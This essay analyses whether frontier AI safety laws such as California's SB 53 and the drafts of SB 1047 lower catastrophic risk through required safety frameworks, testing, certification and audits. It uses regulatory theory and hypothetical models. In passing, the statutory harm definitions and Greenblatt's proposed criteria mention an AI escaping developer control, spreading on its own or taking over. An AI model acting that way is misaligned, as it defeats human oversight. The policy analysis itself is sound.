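# Whether Mandated Safety Documentation and Certification Reduce Catastrophic AI Risk

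## What the laws ask developers to write, and how writing could lower risk

Frontier AI safety laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to plan for the catastrophes those models might cause, and to put much of that planning in writing. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. The European Union's 2024 AI Act places related duties on developers of a wider set of models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026. It lists four duties common to all nine: write a safety framework (a plan for finding and managing severe risks), publish it, assess each model's dangers, and act to reduce them.

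People disagree about whether any of this makes a catastrophe less likely. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers are right to begin with mandated transparency, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Critics call the duties costly and vague, and some doubt that meeting them makes a company any safer. That doubt is reasonable on its face, because a document can lower risk only if the people who write or read it then act differently. It cannot by itself block a dangerous request or stop a thief from copying a model.

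### The models and the harms

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad set of data and that people can adapt to many different tasks. A 2025 report to California's governor, summarised in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), describes frontier models as the "most capable" of these. That description is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know whether the law covers it. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), therefore defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which engineers call FLOPs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that a single Nvidia A100 chip can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 of these operations in a week. At that rate, reaching California's threshold would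 take roughly ten thousand such chips running at full speed for a year.

The laws set thresholds by training computation rather than capability mostly because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that capabilities are often discovered only after training, or even after release. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, however, and the chip supplier can check the figure. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models. Because computation costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms.

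Training compute is still a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute each year. Compute also matters when a model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a system that compensates by sampling many answers or reasoning at length. SB 53 counts the compute used for training and later fine-tuning, but not what the model uses when it answers. The largest training runs have also grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler, and at that pace they would pass a threshold set ten times above today's largest run in about twenty months. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against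 basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. SB 53 uses its threshold as a filter. Crossing it gives the state very little information about how dangerous a model is, but makes the developer responsible for finding out.

The laws focus on a narrow set of very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. The other American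 bills aim at similar harms, with thresholds between 50 and 100 deaths, although CSIS notes that not all of them include loss of control. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

### Five duties

Talk of "safety testing" or "transparency requirements" often runs together five duties that a law can impose separately.

- Publishing a plan: SB 53 requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to post a safety framework on its website and to follow it.
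- Testing a model: the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, a line ten times lower than California's.
- Certifying a result, which means formally stating that a model or company meets a set requirement: US workplace rules make chemical plants certify their operating procedures every year, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have brought certification to AI.
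- Submitting to a third-party audit: Illinois's SB 315 obliges developers to have an outside body examine them.
- Reporting an incident: SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger.

A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, it can publish a good plan but test nothing, or test thoroughly but share none of the results. SB 53 imposes the first and last duties in full. It requires testing only indirectly. The developer must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities, follow that description, and summarise the results in a model report (which the law calls a "transparency report") when it releases the model. The law doesn't specify how hard the tests must be or what counts as passing. On audits, it requires the developer only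 to disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

### Why regulators let firms write their own rules

That looseness is deliberate and has precedents outside AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort safety rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. The government can prescribe the measure, such as equipment a factory must install. It can prescribe the outcome, such as a cap on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the factory decide how to stay under it. The third approach, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, requires the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, usually, carry out that plan.

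American meat inspection shows the difference. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. From the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture instead made each plant trace its process from start to finish, identify the points where contamination could get in or be stopped, set its own limit at each point, and keep records showing that it stayed within those limits.

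Requiring specific safety measures works well when firms operate alike and their technology changes little, because one good rule then fits every firm for a long time. Requiring specific outcomes works well when the government can easily measure the harm. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer argue, regulators must rely mainly on firms' better knowledge of their own operations, and requiring firms to plan is one way to use that knowledge.

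AI seems hard to regulate through either fixed design rules or measured outcomes. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI systems vary too much, and change too quickly, for fixed design rules or one uniform test. They give the example of a rule that forbids developers to use race as a variable. A model can still pick up the same discrimination from postal codes, and the rule may stop the developer from looking for it. A regulator also can't measure the outcome when the outcome is that no catastrophe occurs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check the claims. A California Assembly committee, analysing an earlier draft, wrote that the bill set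 no particular standards for the plans and simply made developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that regulators who know too little to write the rules may also know too little to recognise a bad plan. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant who could see whether the plant was following its plan, but most lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good.

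### Five steps from a document to lower risk

For a writing duty to make a catastrophe less likely, a chain of events has to run to the end:

1. The duty makes the developer look for a hazard it would otherwise have missed.
2. The developer's tests are good enough to find the hazard.
3. The finding changes how the company trains the model, what safeguards it adds, or when and whether it releases the model.
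4. Someone outside the company can tell when the finding has changed nothing.
5. Hiding or ignoring the finding costs the company more than it saves.

"Safeguard" here means a measure that actually lowers risk, such as a misuse filter or a lock on the model's files, not a written description of one.

Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, has tested earlier models for hacking and for questions about known poisons. The law now requires it to write down how it would recognise a model that could help with a biological weapon. While drafting this, a staff biologist notices that no test covers troubleshooting, such as advising an amateur whose cultures keep dying. The company therefore runs a trial with a harmless stand-in procedure. Three of twenty volunteers with only a search engine produce a workable protocol, compared with eleven of twenty with Heron. The company's framework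 bars it from releasing a model that more than doubles the success rate, so it holds Heron back for six weeks, trains it to refuse such requests, adds a filter, and repeats the trial. This time four of the twenty volunteers with Heron succeed. Because the framework gives the limit and the model report gives both results, an auditor, a state official or an employee who has seen the raw data can check the results against the limit.

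Suppose the six-week delay costs the company $30 million in lost sales. If the fine for ignoring the framework is $10 million and the chance of getting caught is one in five, the company can expect to pay $2 million for ignoring it, so it would do better financially to release Heron at once. That would be true even if it were certain to be caught. At one-in-five odds, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to change the decision. Lawsuits, resignations and lost customers add to the penalty for getting caught, so a modest fine can sometimes be enough. Coglianese and Lazer express this choice as a small model, in which M is what a firm gains by carrying out its plan (negative if the plan costs more than it brings in) and P₂ is the penalty it expects for not carrying it out. The firm carries out the plan when M is greater than −P₂. For Heron, M is −$30 million and P₂ is $2 million, so the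 company would not carry out its plan.

In this model, making firms fix the problems they find can discourage them from taking the first step, studying their hazards. Suppose a firm sees a one-in-ten chance that a study will turn up an improvement worth $1 million. The study is then worth $100,000 to the firm. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the study will turn up a problem the regulator makes the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not do the study. A law that forces firms to act on what they find therefore also needs a penalty for failing to search, which Coglianese and Lazer write as P₁.

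### Paper compliance

Paper compliance means meeting a written duty without reducing the risk the duty was meant to reduce. It need not involve lying, and outsiders may be unable to tell it from real compliance. Heron's developer could have published a framework and a model report in the same format and on the same web page even if any one of the steps had failed. The drafting team might have copied last year's list of hazards, or tested Heron with a multiple-choice quiz, which is a poor measure of troubleshooting ability. Managers might have fixed the release date first and had the trial written up afterwards. The report might have described risks as "within acceptable limits" without giving numbers. Or it might have given the numbers, but the fine might have been too small to affect the developer's decisions.

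Meat and fish processors provide real examples. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, all of them had plans, but it found significant violations of the planning rules at 44. At 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete, which is a failure at the first step. The 47 were under 1% of the plants the department inspects, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Fish processors had a problem at the fourth step. The Food and Drug Administration visited them once a year and looked at a single product line, and in about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector saw only paperwork.

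AI developers do not face even a yearly inspection under SB 53, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. Coglianese and Lazer identify a deeper difficulty. Firms are made to plan because they can spot hazards no inspector would find, but those are also the hazards they can most easily leave out of their plans.

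Not every company needs all five steps. A company that would fix any problem it knew about needs only the first three, and a duty to plan may be enough for it. Coglianese and Lazer think firms more commonly have too little reason of their own to plan or to follow through. A mandate also changes little for a developer that was already doing the work. SB 53's preamble says that the major AI developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice before the law required them, and it justifies the mandate by citing developers whose reporting was inconsistent. A company publishing a framework after a law took effect is therefore weak evidence that the law made a difference. Stronger evidence would be that the company looked for, found or held back something that it otherwise would not have.

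### Why nobody can count the catastrophes avoided

If Heron had been released without its filter, probably nothing would have happened, which makes the effect of these laws very hard to observe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a law halves the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe is then about 90% without the law and 95% with it. We could learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the law had reduced the risk, and a single catastrophe would not be conclusive either.

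Food regulators could measure outcomes more easily, because food poisoning is common. After the planning rules came in, the share of meat samples with salmonella fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from the main food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures don't control for anything else that changed. Still, the improvement is surprising given that 44 of 47 plants had defective plans. Perhaps defective plans did some good anyway, or perhaps something else reduced contamination. Either way, counting violations would not have reliably shown how many people were falling ill.

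AI has no equivalent of the salmonella count. The evidence has to come partly from what developers did differently, such as adding a test, delaying a release or strengthening a safeguard. The rest has to come from other fields, where similar paperwork was already in place before harms that were common enough to count or disasters that were later investigated.

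## California's SB 1047 as first written: certifying that a model is safe

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in February 2024. Under the version of March 20, a company about to train a very large model had to decide whether it could rule out that the model would be dangerous, which is harder than writing a plan. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from nearly every other duty in the bill. If it could not, it had to add safeguards, write a protocol, run tests and certify its compliance every year. In June 2024 an Assembly committee removed this exemption, so developers of harmless models then owed much the same paperwork as developers of dangerous ones.

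### What the developer had to rule out

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, along with any smaller model likely to perform as well as one of that size from 2024. An analysis of the March text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), lists the harms that made a capability "hazardous":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
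- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal if a person did them
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

The bill treated a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be much harder to cause without a covered model. This included capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring them out.

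Under California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as introduced, certifying that a model was safe meant making a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability "or may come close to possessing" one. The developer also had to allow for a safety margin and for changes people might make to the model after training.

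The certificates would go to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division would review them, publish summaries, issue guidance, advise the attorney general on violations, and charge developers fees to cover its costs.

### One model's route through the bill

Suppose a company wants to train a model, Plover, with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the line.

The bill offered one specific ground for a determination before training. Plover would qualify if it was going to score lower on every relevant benchmark (a standard test of ability) than a model that already had a determination, or than a model outside the bill that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. Wiener put the largest models of early 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, so Plover would probably be stronger than any model available for comparison, and its developer couldn't use this ground. A company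 a year behind could use it, but would have to predict the scores of an untrained model, choose which benchmarks were relevant, and decide what counted as "manifestly" lacking hazardous capabilities. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought most developers would be unable to make the determination before training.

Before training starts, the company has to protect Plover against theft, including by sophisticated state-backed hackers. The protection has to be "appropriate" to the model's risks, though nobody has tested the model yet. The company also has to be able to shut down every copy it controls and follow all "covered guidance", a term that caused much of the later trouble. It has to write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, send it to the division and review it every year. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remains after these steps, the company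 must not start training, but the bill set no figure for how much risk is unreasonable.

The protocol had to specify the tests the company would run and the results that would count as passing, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. This was probably the most useful requirement in the procedure, because a company that has filed its passing standard with the state can't quietly lower it when a model does poorly close to launch.

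Then the company trains Plover and tests it. Suppose the biological test is a harmless laboratory task with twelve stages. Volunteers with a search engine get through four stages on average, volunteers with Plover get through five, and volunteers with a version that outside experts have fine-tuned get through seven, but nobody finishes. Two biologists could disagree about whether seven out of twelve is "close". One may think the last three stages are the hard ones, so Plover is still far from finishing. The other may point out that a month of fine-tuning added two stages and that next year's tools could add more. The bill required a "reasonable margin for safety" but did not set one, so someone who worked for the company had to choose between the two biologists' views.

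If the company decides Plover passes, it sends the division its reasoning, methods and results no later than 30 days after release. Nearly all its other duties then end. If it decides Plover fails, it can still release the model, provided it has "reasonable safeguards" against critical harm, including harm by people who modify the model, and no unreasonable risk remains. It must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Each year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, must certify compliance, describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the protocol isn't enough.

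The company might also wrongly certify Plover as safe. The bill excused a good-faith error in a determination made before training if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model. It did not excuse an "unreasonable" determination, which included one that missed a danger another developer of a comparable model had already identified. The clause did not require that the finding had been published.

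### The phrases critics attacked

The state's main business lobby, the California Chamber of Commerce, led the opposition. CalChamber (2024) called the requirements "confusing and infeasible". The Senate Judiciary Committee supported the bill's aims but conceded much of this criticism. It called the bill's language at the time "arguably overly vague" and noted that many definitions and standards depended on the word "reasonable".

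Because the bill required developers to rule out even coming close to a hazardous capability, critics claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) quotes opponents at Caltech who thought that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". It replies that the bill asked only for "reasonable assurance", which the bill said did not mean full or practical certainty. This is a good answer for the June text, which contained that definition, but a weaker one for the March text, which required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability without a similar qualification. Better wording could not have settled the Plover question, because there was no agreed way to measure how far a model is from a dangerous ability.

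Covered guidance was easier to attack, because some of it did not exist. In the March text, it included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from the Frontier Model Division, which the bill had yet to create. It also included industry best practices, practices that academic or nonprofit experts generally recognised, and the standards of unnamed standards bodies. The business coalition objected that nobody knew what would qualify. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, similarly warned in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". Wiener answered that he had left the definition open on purpose because the field would keep changing. His argument has some merit, but the bill required developers to implement *all* covered guidance, so full compliance could have been impossible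 if two respected bodies disagreed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on April 16, dropped the academics, the nonprofits and the standards bodies from the list.

The catch-all for threats of "comparable severity" raised a different worry, that it might cover a popular model that contributed to thousands of small medical errors or email scams together costing $500 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favoured the bill, argued in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024) that such losses would not count, because the bill would not have needed to mention critical infrastructure or autonomous crime if money alone were enough. He still wanted clearer wording.

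The worst-drafted part of the bill exempted "derivative models" from most of the duties. It defined these as modified or unmodified copies of another model, or as a model combined with other software, and set no limit on the modification. A company could in principle take another developer's published model, train it with ten times the original computation, and call the result a derivative. The original developer might then have been responsible for abilities it had no part in creating. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) points out that a developer could even copy its own model onto different hardware, change nothing, and claim the exemption for the copy.

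Legislators tried to fix this with numerical thresholds. By June 5 a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computation used to train the original. The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP, though it doubted that its own figure made sense. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read). OpenAI's guidance suggests that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, one part in 65 million, can begin to change a model's behaviour. The original developer would thus have remained responsible for changes that required little computation and were hard to foresee.

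Vagueness did not always make the bill harsher. The open-ended guidance did, but the derivative-model clause would have let dangerous models out.

### The cost, and the perjury dispute

Opponents also said the bill would cost too much. The two committees quote objections about "significant costs" and "additional burdens", but none of these gives a dollar figure for compliance. Dean Ball, who had criticised the bill since its first draft, wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024) that he did not think anyone had met the burden of proving the cost necessary. That is hard to judge without separating several different costs.

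Writing the documents is probably the cheapest part of complying. If the protocol, its yearly review and the certificates took ten people working full time at $400,000 each, the writing would cost $4 million a year. The closest thing to a cost estimate in the debate was for the training itself. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the computation for a model at the threshold would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented chips of an older type. The writing would add about 4% to 6% to that in the first year.

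Testing costs more, because the bill called for outside experts to try to draw out dangerous abilities by fine-tuning. It can also delay a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. If a model stays competitive for two years, six months is a quarter of its useful life. But no law required OpenAI to take those six months, so SB 1047 would have added only the time beyond what a developer already spent.

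The attorney general could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. If computation were the only other cost, the maximum penalty based on Clark's figures would be $7 million to $11 million for a first violation and $21 million to $33 million for later ones. If there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could also order the company to delete the model.

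The threat of prison got far more attention than the fines. Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, promoted the false idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Brookings explains that a perjury conviction in California requires that the person wilfully stated something they knew to be false. Wiener replied to Y Combinator that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Prosecutors rarely bring the charge because intent is hard to prove. Some critics feared, more narrowly, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company for other reasons, and the legal definition doesn't entirely rule that out.

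The perjury clause was also weak as a safety measure. Someone who runs poor tests and believes the results has not lied, so the clause alone would have discouraged false reports without giving anyone a reason to look harder. It might have left developers better off not knowing about dangers. The rule against unreasonable determinations was meant to address this, and worked much like Coglianese and Lazer's P₁, the penalty for failing to search. But it covered only dangers that another developer or an official body had already found, and the most advanced models may pose dangers that nobody has found yet.

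Supporters' main reply on cost was that the bill would apply to almost no developers. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it covered a "very small handful" of developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train, and that nearly all AI startups would have no new duties. This was true in 2024. But the March text contained no dollar threshold, and computation gets cheaper, so the bill would eventually have covered smaller companies. By June 5 the bill had a $100 million threshold.

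Their other reply was that the leading companies said they already did all this. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly through independent experts. That weakens the complaint about cost and the case for a safety benefit equally. The bill would have had more effect on a company that had made no promise, or one tempted to break its promise when a rival was about to launch.

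### The exemption, and what happened when it went

On April 16 the bill's drafters renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and specified that a developer "may", rather than "shall", consider whether it qualified. The new name made it clearer that the provision was meant to exempt harmless models, since a FLOP threshold alone covers every large model.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who broadly supported the bill, thought this mattered more than the word "limited" suggested. In *Thoughts on SB-1047* (Greenblatt, May 2024), he predicted that the first generation of models above 10^26 FLOP would probably have no hazardous capabilities. If so, most covered models would qualify for the exemption at first. Only the few leading companies would have to build a case from scratch, since the others could point to a stronger model that was already exempt.

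He also thought the bar for a hazardous capability was somewhat too low. In his view AI regulation should mostly address far larger disasters, such as the deaths of more than 100 million people or a takeover by AI. Restrictions that began too early might cost more than they were worth. In particular, they would in practice stop developers from openly publishing models whose dangers were still modest. Greenblatt sketched a replacement, which he called half-baked. A model would count as hazardous if there was more than a 10% chance that it could do any of the following:

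- survive and spread on its own, earning over $1 billion in total and acquiring computers to run on
- more than double the speed of a competent hacking team
- more than double the speed of AI research
- make swinging a US election much cheaper, for instance a fifth of the cost per vote
- let fewer than twenty committed and moderately competent people kill over a million in one incident

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that $500 million was "remarkably high" and that a developer could hardly work out in early testing whether an attack would do that much damage. It proposed dropping the figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. Its point about measurement is strong and also applies to some of Greenblatt's conditions, since no test shows directly whether a model could earn a billion dollars. Greenblatt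 acknowledged that his proposal might matter little if models move quickly from causing $500 million of damage to doubling a country's ability to attack computer systems.

The Assembly's privacy committee approved an amended bill by 8 votes to 0 on June 18, 2024, according to BillSponsor's bill-tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*. The new text, which followed two days later, no longer included the exemption, so the argument over the standard mattered less.

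The Assembly committee gave two reasons. First, it accepted CalChamber's complaint of a "catch-22", in which a developer has to test a model to show that it is safe but may not train it until it has done so. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already answered that complaint in April. The bill never required a determination before training, and a developer that couldn't make one could train the model under safeguards, test it, and claim the exemption then. Second, the Assembly committee argued that the bill rested on the idea that models above a certain size are "inherently risky", so exempting some of them made little sense. But the committee wrote elsewhere in the same analysis that models of 10^26 FLOP "may end up being completely harmless".

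A model with no dangerous capabilities would have faced these duties before and after the change:

| Duty | Exempt before training | Exempt after testing | No exemption (from June 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, shutdown capability and protocol before training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests or assessment of the finished model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards before release | No | No | Whatever is reasonable |
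| Yearly certification | No | No | Yes |
| Certificate from an outside auditor, from 2028 | No | No | Yes |

In July Greenblatt wrote that removing the exemption "probably makes compliance notably more expensive while not improving safety", as far as he could tell. A developer could still argue in its protocol that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but it would have to follow the full procedure to do so. The change would affect companies behind the frontier most, because they could no longer claim the exemption before training. Industry's objection had helped to remove the exemption, even though it would have saved industry more money than any other part of the bill. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, also regretted the loss, and complained that people had wilfully misrepresented the clause "over and over".

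The committee could have made a stronger case for removing the exemption. Developers granted it to themselves, and a company that is exempt if its tests find nothing dangerous has a reason to test gently. Greenblatt himself worried that developers might get away with poor tests. One bad exemption could also lead to others, since every weaker model could rely on it. Removing the exemption may have given some protection against these risks, but they were a reason to check exemptions rather than abolish them. The committee could have required an independent audit for each one. The Future of Life Institute had already asked for independent audits so that companies would not be "grading their own homework", and the committee's own amendments made audits compulsory from 2028.

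The June 20 text instead based a developer's duties on the computing power and money spent on training, whatever the model could do. A company that spent $150 million and 2 × 10^26 FLOP training a model only on weather records would have had to write a protocol against mass-casualty weapons, certify its compliance every year and, from 2028, pay an auditor. A rival that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that gave real help with pathogens would have had none of these duties. From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the computing threshold, but it could not have changed the $100 million floor, and at Clark's prices the rival's training would have cost between $63 million and $99 million.

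## How SB 1047 was rewritten, and why it was vetoed

The bill that reached California's governor had much weaker enforcement provisions than the June text. In August 2024 Wiener removed the perjury clause and the dedicated regulator, and limited fines on developers to violations that had caused harm or created an imminent risk of it. Many of these changes followed requests from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would have been subject to the law. The bill still covered only very large and expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom criticised that limit above all when he vetoed the bill on September 29, so the sponsors had given up a good deal of protection without addressing his main objection.

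### What the amendments changed

Nathan Calvin gives reasons for the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, so the account is sympathetic to the bill. The table compares the June 20 text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attached to its analysis, with the text the California Legislature passed at the end of August.

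| Provision | June text | Final text | Main benefit | Protection given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it | Less vague | Some rigour |
| Yearly sign-off | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Civil statement of compliance | Lower legal cost | Little, as perjury convictions are rare |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board | Lower cost | Staff assigned to review certificates |
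| Fines on developers | Possible for any violation | Only after harm or imminent risk | Lower cost | Most of the fine's deterrent effect before harm |
| Fine-tuned models | Count as new models from 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Same, if fine-tuning also cost over $10 million | Lower cost, less vague | Little at 2024 prices |
| Harms | "Caused or enabled" by a model | "Caused or materially enabled" | Better aimed at serious harm | Cases where the model helped slightly |
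| Protocol | Sent to the state | Published with redactions; full copy to the attorney general on request | None of these, but outsiders could read it | Automatic delivery of the full copy |

Reasonable assurance concerns how confident a developer can be in the result, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. Suppose Plover's developer runs every test its rivals run, and its biologists still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The company has arguably taken reasonable care, but it can't offer much assurance. Courts have applied the reasonable care standard for centuries, and Brookings expected the switch to reasonable care to bring more legal certainty but less rigour in safety. The loss of rigour was probably modest, because the final bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

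The change to the fines mattered more. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it "a big compromise" to hold back serious fines until after large harms. Under the June text, a company that skipped the required tests on a $100 million model could have been fined up to $10 million. Under the final text, it would have faced no fine unless the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent risk to public safety. The harm didn't have to be catastrophic, although Brookings describes it that way. But a missing document or a skipped audit rarely causes harm directly, so the state could seldom have fined a developer for either.

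The final text let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop, without any harm or imminent threat, but it allowed fines only in response to one or the other. The California Legislature's text of June 5 had put that condition on injunctions instead of fines. Brookings overlooks injunctions when it writes that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. Calvin points out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the attorney general would still have needed a strong case.

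An injunction could still have cost a company more than the fine. In the hypothetical Heron example, a six-week delay cost the developer $30 million, three times the maximum first fine on a $100 million model. But someone would have had to spot the violation in time. The June text gave that job to the Frontier Model Division, while the August text left it to auditors, whistleblowers and anyone who read the published protocols.

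The amendments also removed the duty to specify tests and passing results before training. The final text required only a testing procedure before training, and a record of the specific tests and their results before release. Calvin explains that testing is iterative, so a company may be unable to list its tests in advance. That is a fair reason not to demand a complete list, but a weaker one for dropping the passing standard, because a company can commit to a limit, such as "no more than double the success rate of volunteers with a search engine", before it knows exactly how it will test for it.

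The $10 million threshold was meant to reassure people who adapt open models, which anyone can download and modify. It would have changed little at first. At the prices Jack Clark estimated, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost between $21 million and $33 million, so the computing threshold already excluded anyone spending less than $10 million. The dollar figure would have mattered later, as computing got cheaper.

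The final wording of this clause also seems to contain a mistake. It made the original developer responsible for fine-tuned copies that stayed under the computing threshold and whose fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the clause excluded all cheaper modifications. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for those, which was surely the intention. Cheap modifications matter because Brookings reports that a committed person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

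The final bill was stronger in some ways than the June text. It would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, while the June text required an auditor's certificate only from 2028. The June text barred developers from using a model "commercially or publicly" if it posed an unreasonable risk. The final text extended this to any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, which would have covered a company that used a dangerous model only internally. The amendments also narrowed the exception for public information, so a model that pieced together a weapon from obscure virology papers would no longer have been exempt just because an expert could, in principle, have found the same papers.

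### Anthropic's case for waiting until there is harm

Anthropic, in a letter of July 23, 2024, told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. The company wanted less state control over its plans, but it also wanted more liability for developers, itself included. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows which measures best prevent an AI catastrophe.
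2. If the state prescribes measures now, it may prescribe the wrong ones.
3. Before any harm, the state should therefore enforce little more than honesty. A developer must publish a plan, follow it and not lie about it, but may decide what goes in it.
4. If a catastrophe happens and a defect in the plan contributed to it, the developer should share liability. The quality of the plan should count as evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care.

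In its letter, Anthropic used its own experience to support the claim that nobody knows best practice, and it described safety frameworks as still "wet clay". Its own framework was the first in the industry and less than a year old. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting it, yet they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

That argument is convincing for testing dangerous capabilities, but less so for the rest of the bill. Companies already knew how to keep test records, hire auditors and restrict who could copy a file. Anthropic also reported that it had applied its framework to two launches and found it effective for managing risk. If Anthropic could tell that its own plan worked, an informed outsider could presumably tell when another company's plan was hopeless.

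The risk of the state prescribing the wrong measures depended on how much it would prescribe. By late June developers no longer had to implement official guidance, only to "consider" it. Anthropic still worried that the guidance might become binding in practice, because a company facing large fines would be reluctant to depart from it. This was a reasonable fear about an agency with no experience of building frontier models. But a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis quotes a warning that, although early measures may turn out to be useless, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump.

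Enforcing honesty alone would do little about a company that openly discloses a bad plan. Mowshowitz joked that under the bill's bare definition of a protocol, Meta could submit one promising to laugh at safety before each release, and would then be required to follow it. The bill's other requirements ruled that out by requiring a protocol to describe tests and safeguards that amounted to reasonable care. Anthropic's July proposal would have removed most of those requirements, so Meta's imaginary protocol would have been lawful until a catastrophe was imminent or had already happened.

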